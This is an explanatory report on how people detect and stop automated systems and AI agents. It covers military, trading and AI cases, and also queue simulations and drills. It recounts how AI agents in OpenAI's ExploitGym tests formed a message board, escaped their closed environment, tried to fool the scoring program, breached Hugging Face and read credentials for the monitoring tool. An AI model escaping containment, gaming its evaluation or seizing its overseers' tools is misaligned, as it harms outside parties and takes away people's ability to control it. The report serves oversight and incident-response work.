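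By this account, people decided to fire, so the Tornado shootdown isn't a case of a system acting because nobody objected in time. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever its official mode.

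The Ministry of Defence found several other causes. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad and covered weapons from around the world instead of the known Iraqi threat. The Tornado's identification system, which should have answered Patriot's radio challenge, had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second identification system. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could contact headquarters only through a neighbouring unit. The inquiry thought a better view of the surrounding airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that a separate US investigation found no negligence by the Patriot crew.

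Commanders then tried to add a human check. According to Hawley, they kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Soon afterwards, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. A battalion officer ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and its interceptor hit the F/A-18.

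In this case the system did act because nobody stopped it. Standby had been a safe state, but an order that sounded like preparation ended it. The officer either didn't know that the launchers would then fire by themselves or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he hadn't aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

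The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined both shootdowns. Its public summary omits how long the operators had to decide, and its full report is classified. The board blamed poor identification equipment, weak information-sharing between air-defence systems, and a largely automatic procedure better suited to heavy missile attacks. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights and about 60 Patriot units operating, even a very rare error was likely to hit a friendly aircraft.

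The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. It also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because units engaged all nine missiles and none caused damage. The automatic procedure had worked against the threat it was designed for, but those missiles were a tiny share of the objects in the air.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force required Patriot units to get permission for every shot, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that a ballistic missile often arrives before a unit can get permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot faced no more ballistic missiles in that war, so the rule was never tested.

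## Detecting and stopping many agents at once

Most software agents have far more freedom than Patriot units had under the Air Force's rule. They act without requesting approval, so people have to notice a problem themselves before they can intervene.

### When is a stop fast enough?

Stopping an agent prevents serious harm only if

*time to detect + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect < time to serious harm*

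The time to detect and the time to serious harm both start when the agents first go wrong. The time to decide starts at detection and includes working out what is happening and, if necessary, finding somebody with the authority to stop the agents. The time for the stop to take effect starts when that decision is made.

Suppose a fault makes each customer-service agent pay out one wrong $20 refund a minute, and losing $60,000 would put the company in serious trouble. If people need eleven minutes to stop the agents (five to notice the fault, five to decide what to do and one to shut the agents down), ten faulty agents would cost the company $2,200 and a thousand would cost it $220,000. Ten agents would take five hours to lose $60,000, while a thousand would take three minutes.

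If *n* agents each take *r* harmful actions a minute, and each action does *c* of damage, the total damage after *T* minutes is *n r c T*. It reaches *L* after *L/(n r c)* minutes. A company that runs ten times as many agents with the same fault therefore has a tenth of the time to stop them before the damage reaches *L*.

Delay matters even more if the fault spreads. If ten more agents start paying wrong refunds every minute, the total loss after *T* minutes is about $100 × *T*², so doubling the delay quadruples the loss. Stopping the agents after 11 minutes limits the loss to about $12,000, compared with about $48,000 after 22 minutes.

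A single action, such as deleting the only copy of a database, can do serious harm immediately. Someone monitoring the agents can't stop it in time, so the company has to block such actions or require approval beforehand.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its automated order router spent about 45 minutes making trades that no customer wanted, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, reconstructed the failure in its order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

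Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. When Knight installed new code on its eight servers, a technician missed one. The old code on that server no longer kept count of the shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders after it had filled the customer's order. As a result, 212 customer orders led to about 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Between about 8:01 am and the market's opening at 9:30, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails that named the router and described an error in the old function. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, so they missed a chance to find the mistake before trading began.

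When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. They couldn't quickly tell where it came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. Their monitoring software raised no alarms, didn't display the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which set off the old code on those servers too.

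Knight saw the symptom almost at once and spent most of the 45 minutes trying to understand and repair it. The team didn't need to know the cause to disconnect the router. The loss averaged a little over $10 million per minute of faulty trading, although the total also depended on the prices at which Knight later sold the shares.

An automatic limit could have stopped the router much sooner. The account had a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it. Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of roughly $2.5 million per second. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit within the first second. A limit that low might occasionally have interrupted normal trading, but even a $200 million limit could have stopped the router in under two minutes.

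Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. The SEC criticised Knight for fixing that system without considering whether others could send faulty orders too. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case over the 2012 failure, the first the SEC (2013) had brought under its rule on brokers' access to markets.

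### A pause of five seconds

An automatic control did work in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in E-Mini futures, which follow the S&P 500 share index, for five seconds at 2:45:28 pm. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

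Detecting the problem and halting trading took almost no time because the exchange had decided in advance which conditions would trigger a halt. No person could have noticed the problem, understood it and halted trading that quickly. But the halt covered only that contract, and some individual shares kept trading at absurd prices for several more minutes.

Automatic pauses are practical only when a program can measure the danger, such as a sudden fall in price, and pausing does little harm. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, a pause would have done little harm, but dangerous actions were hard to distinguish from assigned work because the testers had told the agents to attack software.

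### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a closed environment, but agents began exchanging messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have been looking mainly for ways to fool the program that scored the exercises.

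METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

The timeline below of how people responded comes mostly from the technical report OpenAI published in August. METR investigated what the agents did but not how OpenAI handled the incident, so its findings don't confirm this part of the account. Times are in UTC.

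| Date | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports suspicious scanning. Responders trace it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advise that the test doesn't need to stop. |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload a shared server, which fails. Responders discover that agents had taken control of it, and take it offline. |
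| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool reports unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. |
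| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents and blocks ExploitGym completely. |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work involving the main model's family. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. |
| 29 July | Staff find another version from the same family and shut it down. |

Hugging Face protected itself from the attack, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits its own AI tools with much of the detection and analysis. The company could cut off access to its systems without knowing whose agents were attacking them.

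OpenAI acted far too late to prevent the agents from gaining administrator access to several groups of machines. The agents gained that access less than 13 hours after they first ran a command on one of Hugging Face's machines. The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the tests came nearly eight days after that first command, and responders then took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the runs. Had they worked at the same speed on 11 July, they would have needed an alert within about seven and a half hours of the first command to stop the agents in time.

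The agents did more damage while responders investigated on 19 July. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. One agent solved its exercise at 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs.

METR also shows how quickly a problem can spread among agents that communicate. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. Many runs then ended at the same moment early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified. METR doesn't know why, so the drop in activity that followed isn't evidence that anyone intervened.

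### Why the warnings didn't lead to a stop

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, responders at OpenAI already knew that agents in ExploitGym were scanning the internal network and using a server as a message board. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the test continue. Scanning may have looked fairly normal in a test of hacking skills.

The leaders responsible for incident response also hadn't heard about the message board when the server failed a week later, and they didn't realise why communication between agents mattered. OpenAI removed the agents' access, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board. Like Knight after its loss in 2011, OpenAI had fixed the specific fault without asking whether something similar could happen another way.

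OpenAI attributes some of the delay to how it divided responsibility. The agents' behaviour didn't fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incidents, and recognising it took knowledge from several specialist teams. Its monitoring of models' written reasoning had also focused on agents doing internal coding rather than research tests like these.

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. The decision of 27 June supports Axios' account, because it was clear at the time that agents were using a server for something it wasn't meant for.

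The three alerts (27 June, 5 July and 19 July) and most of the attack came at weekends. OpenAI doesn't name weekend staffing as a cause, but agents work at full speed on a Sunday, when most people who could stop them are off work.

OpenAI and Hugging Face also took time to compare what they knew. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI discovered its role on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials OpenAI had found and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attackers had used them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. If the companies had compared technical evidence when they spoke on 17 July, they might have made the connection before the further damage of 19 July. It isn't clear, though, whether Hugging Face had found the server's name by then.

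The delay in telling an outside organisation was longer in a case involving Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. A Medicare portal was accessed on 18 June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August but didn't report it to the government until 10 September, 12 weeks after the access and 10 to 40 days after the company knew. Unless officials had noticed the access themselves, they couldn't use that time to check for damage or close the security gap.

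### OpenAI's 30-minute limits

Since the incident, OpenAI has expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responded.

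On 27 June, the test continued because nobody had decided to stop it. The most important change is a new rule that pauses an experiment unless staff can show that it is safe to continue.

This also works better when many alerts arrive at once. Suppose one event sets off 20 severe alerts, and a single responder needs ten minutes to rule out each one. She clears three within the half-hour, and the other 17 experiments pause. Pausing them is inconvenient but rarely hurts anyone. OpenAI's rule is weakest in relying on staff to rule out alerts "conclusively", because staff who have seen dozens of false alarms may start clearing them too easily, just as tired reviewers approve dangerous commands.

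Together, the two limits allow about an hour from when a monitor detects something to when someone has to order a pause. That would have been fast enough to limit the attack on Hugging Face if the monitor had caught it early, but too slow for Knight Capital, which lost $460 million in 45 minutes.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company made the claim after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for. A page alone wouldn't have been enough, since the alert of 27 June reached people who let the test continue.

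OpenAI's report sets no target for how long a stop order should take to reach every agent. The best published measurement is the 5 hours and 34 minutes on 19 July, which covers only the time from the alert to the start of the shutdown.

### What a stop command needs to reach every agent

Stopping a thousand agents first requires knowing where they all are, including sub-agents that other agents started. In Reid and colleagues' example, sub-agents carried on after their supervisor had shut down. OpenAI staff found another version of the model six days after reporting that they had shut down the whole family. The company is now building a tool that can find and halt tests by type of work, type of agent or exercise.

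An operator should also be able to stop the whole group with one command. If the operator has to stop a thousand of the refund agents individually, at two seconds each, the last one runs for another 33 minutes. The agents pay out about $333,000 in wrong refunds during the shutdown.

A stop command has to work without the agents' cooperation. An agent that receives a message to stop might misread it, ignore it or see it only after finishing a long task. It is safer to end the agent's program from outside, or to remove its network access and credentials. The equipment that does this must be out of the agents' reach, which is why it was so serious that OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the monitoring tool.

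A stop command can also fail because the connection is down, as may have happened to Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan. One solution is to give each agent a permit that expires after, say, five minutes unless a control server renews it. If the server can't reach an agent, the agent stops within five minutes anyway. But a fault in the server then stops every agent at once, so each needs a safe state to stop in.

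Stopping agents doesn't undo what they have set up. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. The day before, agents running a different model had regained control of a server using material that earlier agents had left behind. Responders therefore have to prevent new runs from starting, cancel every credential the agents may have obtained, and warn other companies whose systems they may have used.

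The operator needs to know which agents have stopped. If a stop command reaches 99 per cent of a thousand refund agents, the remaining ten still pay out $12,000 an hour. The operator can spot them from a count of agents still running, but not from a "command sent" message. The only way to know that detection and stopping work is to test them in a drill.

### Who may give the order?

The people on duty should be able to pause agents without waiting for a superior. At Knight's average rate of loss, ten minutes spent trying to reach an executive would have cost about $100 million. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Such guidance would have let them act immediately.

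The person on duty also needs to know how sure she should be. Pausing makes sense when

*p H > c*

where *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, *H* the harm that a pause would prevent and *c* the cost of the pause. If a pause would cost $20,000 in lost work and could prevent $5 million of damage, she should pause the agents even if there is only a 1 per cent chance that something is wrong. The break-even point is 0.4 per cent.

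People may wait for much stronger evidence than that, because a false alarm causes obvious disruption and it is clear who to blame, while letting a test continue usually turns out fine. An organisation that wants early stops has to tell its staff in advance that it will accept many unnecessary ones, and then keep its word.

This authority should cover only pauses that leave the agents in a safe state. Ordering every robotaxi in a city to brake immediately could block ambulances, and disconnecting agents halfway through a database migration could leave a shop unable to take orders. The person on duty for such systems needs less drastic options she can use freely, such as refusing new trips or preventing agents from starting new tasks. More dangerous shutdowns may justify a second opinion, if someone who can give it is always on duty.

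Restarting agents should be harder than stopping them, because it is rarely as urgent. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a server, and four days later agents attacked Hugging Face. The company now reviews each type of work separately before allowing that work to resume, and plans to specify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. OpenAI doesn't say in its report which staff will hold those powers.

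## Testing the bottleneck in simulations and exercises

An organisation can test how well its reviewers and stop commands would work in a surge before a real one happens. It can simulate the queue on a computer, have people oversee simulated machines, slip known dangers into reviewers' work, or have staff act out an emergency in their own jobs.

| Method | What the testers need | What they measure | What they can miss |
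|---|---|---|---|
| Computer simulation | arrival rates and service times | waits, queue length, utilisation | mistakes, tiredness, slow noticing |
| People at simulated consoles | a simulator and volunteers | response times, errors, workload | habits formed over months of real work |
| Planted hazards | dangerous requests that do no harm if approved | share of dangers refused | dangers nobody thought of planting |
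| Exercises | a scenario and the people who would respond | who decides what, and how quickly | anything outside the scenario |

### Simulating the queue

The simplest simulation fits in a spreadsheet. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on human review of AI output, tracks the backlog from one period to the next with

*Qₜ₊₁ = max(0, Qₜ + Aₜ − K)*

where *Qₜ* is the review work waiting at the start of period *t*, *Aₜ* the new work that arrives, and *K* the most time reviewers can spend, all in hours. Suppose a team can do 40 hours of review a day and usually receives 30. If an extra 100 hours of work arrives one Monday, 90 hours are left that evening, and the team doesn't clear them until the end of Friday of the following week.

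Saephan and Sadler (2025), of NASA's Ames Research Center, built a more detailed simulation in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*. One remote pilot is in charge of 4 to 12 air taxis flying between San Jose airport and San Francisco's ferry terminal, and has to call a control tower at fixed points on the route. They model these radio calls as a queue. The pilot asks for permission instead of giving it, but the calls still have to wait for one person's attention.

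The service times came from an earlier experiment in which 12 licensed pilots managed either 4 or 12 simulated aircraft. Saephan and Sadler timed 1,075 recorded exchanges, from when the pilot pressed the talk button until the exchange ended. The average was 14.6 seconds with 4 aircraft and 13.6 with 12. The simulation used slightly higher values, 14.7 and 13.8 seconds, and used estimates from a fitted curve for fleet sizes in between.

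Saephan and Sadler then used a Monte Carlo method, running 1,000 half-hour simulations for each fleet size and averaging the results. In each run, the program placed the aircraft at random along the route and moved them forward one second at a time. Whenever an aircraft reached a calling point, the program added a call to the queue, and the simulated pilot took calls in order of arrival.

| Aircraft | Utilisation | Mean wait before a call starts | Longest queue in a run, on average |
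|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 s | 1.4 calls |
| 6 | 42% | 10 s | 2.1 calls |
| 8 | 55% | 17 s | 2.9 calls |
| 10 | 68% | 30 s | 3.9 calls |
| 12 | 80% | 56 s | 5.3 calls |

Tripling the fleet from 4 to 12 aircraft nearly triples the pilot's utilisation but increases the mean wait almost tenfold. In one run with 12 aircraft, the pilot would have talked for eleven and a half minutes without a break.

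Pilots' utilisation predicted their peak queue length poorly. Among runs with the same number of aircraft, the least busy pilots often had some of the longest queues, because their calls came in clumps with idle time between them. A company that tests its reviewers should therefore record peak queue length as well as utilisation.

Saephan and Sadler note that 6 to 10 aircraft keep the pilot busy 40 to 70 per cent of the time, the range in which earlier research found good performance, though they doubt that the range applies to every kind of operation. The result also calls for caution because the simulated pilot never makes a mistake. In the earlier experiment, wrong callsigns and radio frequencies were common even with 4 aircraft, and pilots with 12 rated their workload near the top of the scale.

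One simplification in Saephan and Sadler's study lengthens the calculated waiting times, and another shortens them. They used the formula for a single reviewer whose service times vary at random, although every call in their simulation takes the same time. With equal service times and the same random arrivals, queueing theory gives half the wait, or about 28 seconds with 12 aircraft. But the simulated pilot also moves from one call to the next instantly, which Saephan and Sadler describe as the best case. With 12 aircraft, four extra seconds per call would take utilisation above 100 per cent, and the queue would keep growing.

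The simulation also leaves out events that would make all the aircraft call at once, though calls sometimes bunch by chance. If a sudden airspace closure made 12 aircraft call together, and each call took 13.8 seconds, the last call would end after about 2 minutes and 45 seconds. Anyone who adapts this method to approval requests has to add such events.

A simulation or exercise that tests a surge in requests may need to change how long reviews take during the surge. In a simulated review queue in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026), a faulty piece of work takes five times as long to check as a sound one. At that ratio, the average review takes 1.4 times as long as a review of sound work if one request in ten is faulty, and 2.6 times as long if a bad software update makes four in ten faulty. The update would nearly double the average review time just as the number of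 requests jumped.

Agents can ask again after a refusal, and a simulation that leaves out these repeat requests would underestimate the load on human overseers. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a US Navy laboratory's plan to model an operator, software and vehicles as a network of queues, in which a task can return to somebody who has already dealt with it.

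It is harder to simulate how reviewers respond to the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models people who check AI-generated drafts, points out that careful checking delays more tasks as the queue grows. Simulated reviewers who always take a minute don't rush as real ones might, so the simulation can overestimate the waits and can't show the dangers that rushed reviewers would miss.

### People at simulated consoles

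Console experiments show how people change their behaviour as their workload grows. Researchers seat volunteers at a realistic control screen, add machines or problems, and record response times and mistakes. The experiment with four drones used this method. Some researchers also give participants a minor second task, such as answering questions in a chat window. People who answer fewer questions presumably have less attention to spare.

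Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, used this technique at Brigham Young University to study what happens when two people share a group of robots. Of their 48 participants, 16 worked alone and 32 worked in pairs. Participants used six robots to search simulated buildings for bombs, and half of the individuals and pairs also had eight robots that cleared mines outdoors. A "commander" asked a question about the scene every 12 or 13 seconds. Partners saw the same map and could send each other messages, but nobody told them how to divide the work.

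With both kinds of robot, people in pairs answered 42 per cent more of the commander's questions than people working alone, and they reported 27 per cent less time pressure. Each person in a pair also kept fewer robots active than a person working alone did, so having a partner seemed to give people spare capacity.

However, pairs found only slightly more mines than people working alone, averaging about 30 compared with 28. Whetten and colleagues think this was because most mines lay near the entrances to buildings, and the rest were harder to find and mattered less. They call this task diffusion. Answering some approval requests doesn't make the rest harder to review, so a second reviewer should help more with a queue of requests than a second person did with the mines.

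In many pairs, one partner concentrated on mines and the other on bombs. The more unevenly partners split the mine-clearing robots, the more mines the pair found, with a correlation of 0.89. But the pairs chose how to split the work, so the better teams may simply have been the ones that thought of specialising.

Whetten and colleagues then used a computer simulation to study the value of spare capacity. Each robot's performance rose while a person attended to it and fell while the person was away. Teams did best when the person had about half of her time free, because she could return to robots before they needed attention. Two people with five robots each also outperformed one person with ten, even after Whetten and colleagues deducted 20 per cent for the effort of communicating.

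They caution that the 50 per cent figure depends on their assumptions. In the model, extra attention improves a robot's work, which is often untrue of an agent that only needs a yes or no. The model also leaves out mistakes, time lost in switching, and surges. Surges are probably the better reason to give reviewers spare time, but neither the experiment nor the simulation included one.

*Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, by Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson, uses data from a NASA trial in which pilots each supervised 12 simulated food-delivery drones over San Diego. Twice in each 15-minute session, the authorities closed part of the airspace, for example because of a fire, so two or four drones needed new routes at once. In half of the sessions, the computer suggested the routes.

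The researchers recorded the time from the alert to the end of the pilot's first spoken instruction, the time to the first new route, and the time the pilot spent on each drone. They used these measurements to predict whether a pilot would rate the workload as above or below the middle of the range. The best predictions were right 64 to 76 per cent of the time, compared with about half for guessing. The time to the first new route helped to predict all four kinds of workload studied, while the number of drones affected helped to predict only one. The time people take to start dealing with a problem may therefore be a better indicator of their workload than the number of machines affected.

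This design is useful for testing approval surges, but the results don't show how long the last drone waited. Because of the pandemic, pilots took part by video and told a researcher which buttons to press, so the delays include the time they spent talking. Chandarana and colleagues analysed ten pilots and left out the closures near high ground, which were probably the hardest. At most a third of the drones had a problem at the same time.

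Other trials have used small fleets. Aircraft developer Wisk Aero and NASA tested one supervisor with three autonomous aircraft and measured response times, task delays and workload, according to AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*. Unmanned Airspace adds that real air traffic controllers took part and that the scenarios included worst cases. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* reports that pilots successfully supervised four aircraft in complex situations. Aerospace America reports that researchers at NASA's Langley centre found that people could concentrate on only one problem at a time. After showing participants still images of a screen with ten vehicles, the researchers concluded that going from four to ten would fundamentally change the task. These trials don't justify simply multiplying results from a test with four agents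 to predict how oversight would work at a company with hundreds.

An experimenter can also set utilisation directly instead of raising it by adding machines. In *Interruptions in Multi-Vehicle Supervision (DRACO)*, Chancey and Politowicz (2024) planned to show 30 participants recordings of two or four aircraft in flight and interrupt the participants with a memory task for a chosen share of the time. The recording would stop at random moments, and the participant would have to say where the aircraft were and what they were doing. Varying the share around 70 per cent would be a fair way to test the rule of thumb that people perform worse above that level. The same method could work with approval requests in place of the memory task.

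### Planting hazards when reviewers are busy

When Anthropic planted dangerous commands in a test, paid testers refused few of them, even early in a session. To learn how a surge affects reviewers, a company has to plant hazards at different queue lengths and compare the results.

Reid and colleagues suggest testing reviewers with invented failures, outputs known to be bad, and replays of real near misses. The right answer to an invented case is known from the start. For a real near miss, they suggest first having people judge it with plenty of time, then measuring how often reviewers reach the same answer under a normal load. This separates hazards that reviewers miss because they are rushed from those they would never have recognised.

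*Flow-by-Flow* proposes plotting workload against errors for each type of task, using records of missed defects, wrong approvals and decisions later reversed. It recommends setting the workload limit for that task safely below the point where errors begin to rise, and periodically planting errors to check that the limit still holds. Records alone would be slow to reveal a problem, since nobody knows about a dangerous approval until it causes damage.

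*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment in which people supervised up to eight simulated combat drones that proposed their own targets. The proposals were usually correct, and the operators began accepting them automatically, so the drones attacked more things that weren't targets. If the test had included only correct proposals, the same operators would have looked fast and accurate.

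A reviewer who refuses everything catches every planted hazard, so testers should also plant harmless requests that look alarming and count how many she wrongly refuses. The planted hazards must also cause no harm if she approves them. Anthropic's vendor ensured this by changing only the text on the screen. In a live system, a program outside the agent's control can block the planted action whatever the reviewer decides.

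Deciding how often to plant hazards is harder. If one request in ten is a planted hazard, reviewers will soon start watching for them, but at one in 200, results come in very slowly when surges are rare. At that rate, six reviewers who each answer 60 requests an hour would together see fewer than two hazards in a busy hour. If the company had one such hour a month, it would need almost three years to collect 60 results, so it is quicker to create surges than to wait for them.

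### How an exercise works

*Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, 2026) describes tabletop exercises, in which small groups work through a complex scenario under time pressure. Tabletops cost much less than technical exercises on simulated networks and can include managers as well as engineers. They also suit questions about systems that don't exist yet. In the NASA study *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, for example, Wolter and Davikoff had experts talk through how one remote pilot should hand aircraft to another.

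The Federal Emergency Management Agency publishes the standard US guidance on emergency exercises, the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP). HSEEP distinguishes discussion-based exercises, such as tabletops and games, from operations-based ones, in which people carry out the tasks. The smallest operations-based exercise is a drill of a single task, such as shutting down a server. In a functional exercise, staff make real decisions in real time while controllers simulate events in the field. A full-scale exercise also involves sending out people and equipment.

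The planners write the events in advance as a list of "injects", with the time of each one, who delivers it, who receives it and the response they expect. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) proposes a good sequence for testing judgement in a tabletop exercise about an online influence campaign. It starts with an ambiguous sign of trouble, then adds apparent confirmation and pressure to react. The measures include how long analysts take to form a hypothesis and how often they blame somebody too soon.

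Controllers deliver the injects, play anyone who isn't taking part, and keep the exercise safe. If the participants solve a problem early, a controller can bring the next inject forward. Evaluators record what people do and when, but don't help them. Afterwards, the organisers write an after-action report that compares what happened with the aims of the exercise. An improvement plan then assigns someone to fix each weakness by a deadline.

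A discussion is good at exposing missing rules. If two managers each think the other has the power to stop the agents, they will probably find out within minutes. Only a live drill can measure delay, though, because someone at the table can say "I would call the on-call engineer" in three seconds, while the actual call might take 20 minutes on a Sunday night.

### Exercises that have involved AI

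The US Air Force timed people and AI tools in a series of 2025 experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second experiment, the software matched weapons to targets. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), it made recommendations in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for roughly 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent ten seconds on each option would need more than 16 hours to review one tool's output.

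The third experiment, in September 2025, covered whole plans, such as how to move aircraft away from a damaged base. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to produce plans, 48 per cent of which were workable. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were workable. The simulator couldn't handle weather, so staff fed in events such as an airfield closure by hand, which is a practical way to add injects that the software doesn't support.

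The comparison put the human participants at a disadvantage, since their 19 minutes was the time they took on an unfamiliar job under pressure. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) quotes the officer in charge, Colonel John Ohlund, as saying that the problems were deliberately outside the participants' normal training. They had about 20 pages of background to absorb and an hour to solve the problems. The developers of the best tool had converted all that material into a form their software could read.

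The Air Force stresses that people still make the final decision, but none of these accounts gives the time an officer took to check and approve a plan, which matters more for oversight than the planning time. If approval took ten minutes, a tool that cut planning from 19 minutes to one would shorten the whole process from 29 minutes to 11, and most of the remaining time would be spent on approval.

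In June 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the US government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents with private companies. More than 50 experts spent four hours on a simulated incident, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. They practised sharing information, and CISA used the lessons for a guide to working together during incidents. Both could help with the sort of delay that kept OpenAI and Hugging Face from connecting their evidence, but the announcement doesn't include decision times.

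AI laboratories hold exercises too. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* (October 2026). The description suggests tabletop discussions more than live drills, and it includes no response times.

None of these exercises measured an approval queue. The Air Force measured planning time, CISA practised cooperation, and OpenAI has described discussions. A company still has to find out for itself how long hundreds of agents would wait for a few reviewers in an emergency, and how many dangerous requests would get through.

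### A test for 500 agents and six reviewers

Suppose a company has six reviewers and 500 coding agents. The agents together make about 200 approval requests an hour, and each reviewer needs about a minute per request. The company could run a live drill with planted hazards in one morning. The agents should work in a copy of the company's systems with made-up data. The drill also needs a separate off switch that only the controller holds, because the Hugging Face attack began in a test environment that OpenAI had meant to be closed.

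| Time | What the controller does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | lets the agents work normally | ordinary waits and refusals |
| 9:55 | takes two reviewers away without telling the others | whether requests still go to people who have left |
| 10:00 | loads a faulty update to the shared permission rules, so that 300 agents need approval for a routine command within a minute | a common cause |
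| 9:00–11:30 | plants 24 dangerous requests and 24 harmless ones that look dangerous | the quality of review |
| 11:30 | sends the engineer on duty an ambiguous alert about copied customer data | noticing and deciding |
| 11:40 | sends clear evidence that agents are copying the data | deciding under pressure |
| From the stop order | counts the agents still running | whether the order reaches them all |

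Before the test, the company should simulate it to know what to expect. Four reviewers can answer 240 requests an hour, so the last of the 300 would get an answer after 75 minutes. Clearing the whole backlog, including requests that arrive in the meantime, would take about three and a half hours. The earlier formula gives 300/(240 − 200), or seven and a half hours, which is too long because it counts new requests at the usual rate, even though an agent waiting for an answer can't make another request. With all six reviewers, clearing the backlog would take less than an hour and a half.

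**Waiting times.** The company should record the median wait, the 95th percentile (the wait that one request in 20 exceeds) and the share of requests that get no answer. Comparing two ways to distribute the 300 requests shows why it needs all three. In one, the reviewers share a queue. In the other, the software gives 50 requests to each of the six reviewers, including the two who have left.

| By 11:30 | Shared queue | Separate inboxes |
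|---|---|---|
| Requests answered | 300 | 200 |
| Median wait of those answered | 38 min | 25 min |
| Median wait of all 300 | 38 min | 38 min |
| 95th percentile of all 300 | 71 min | no answer |

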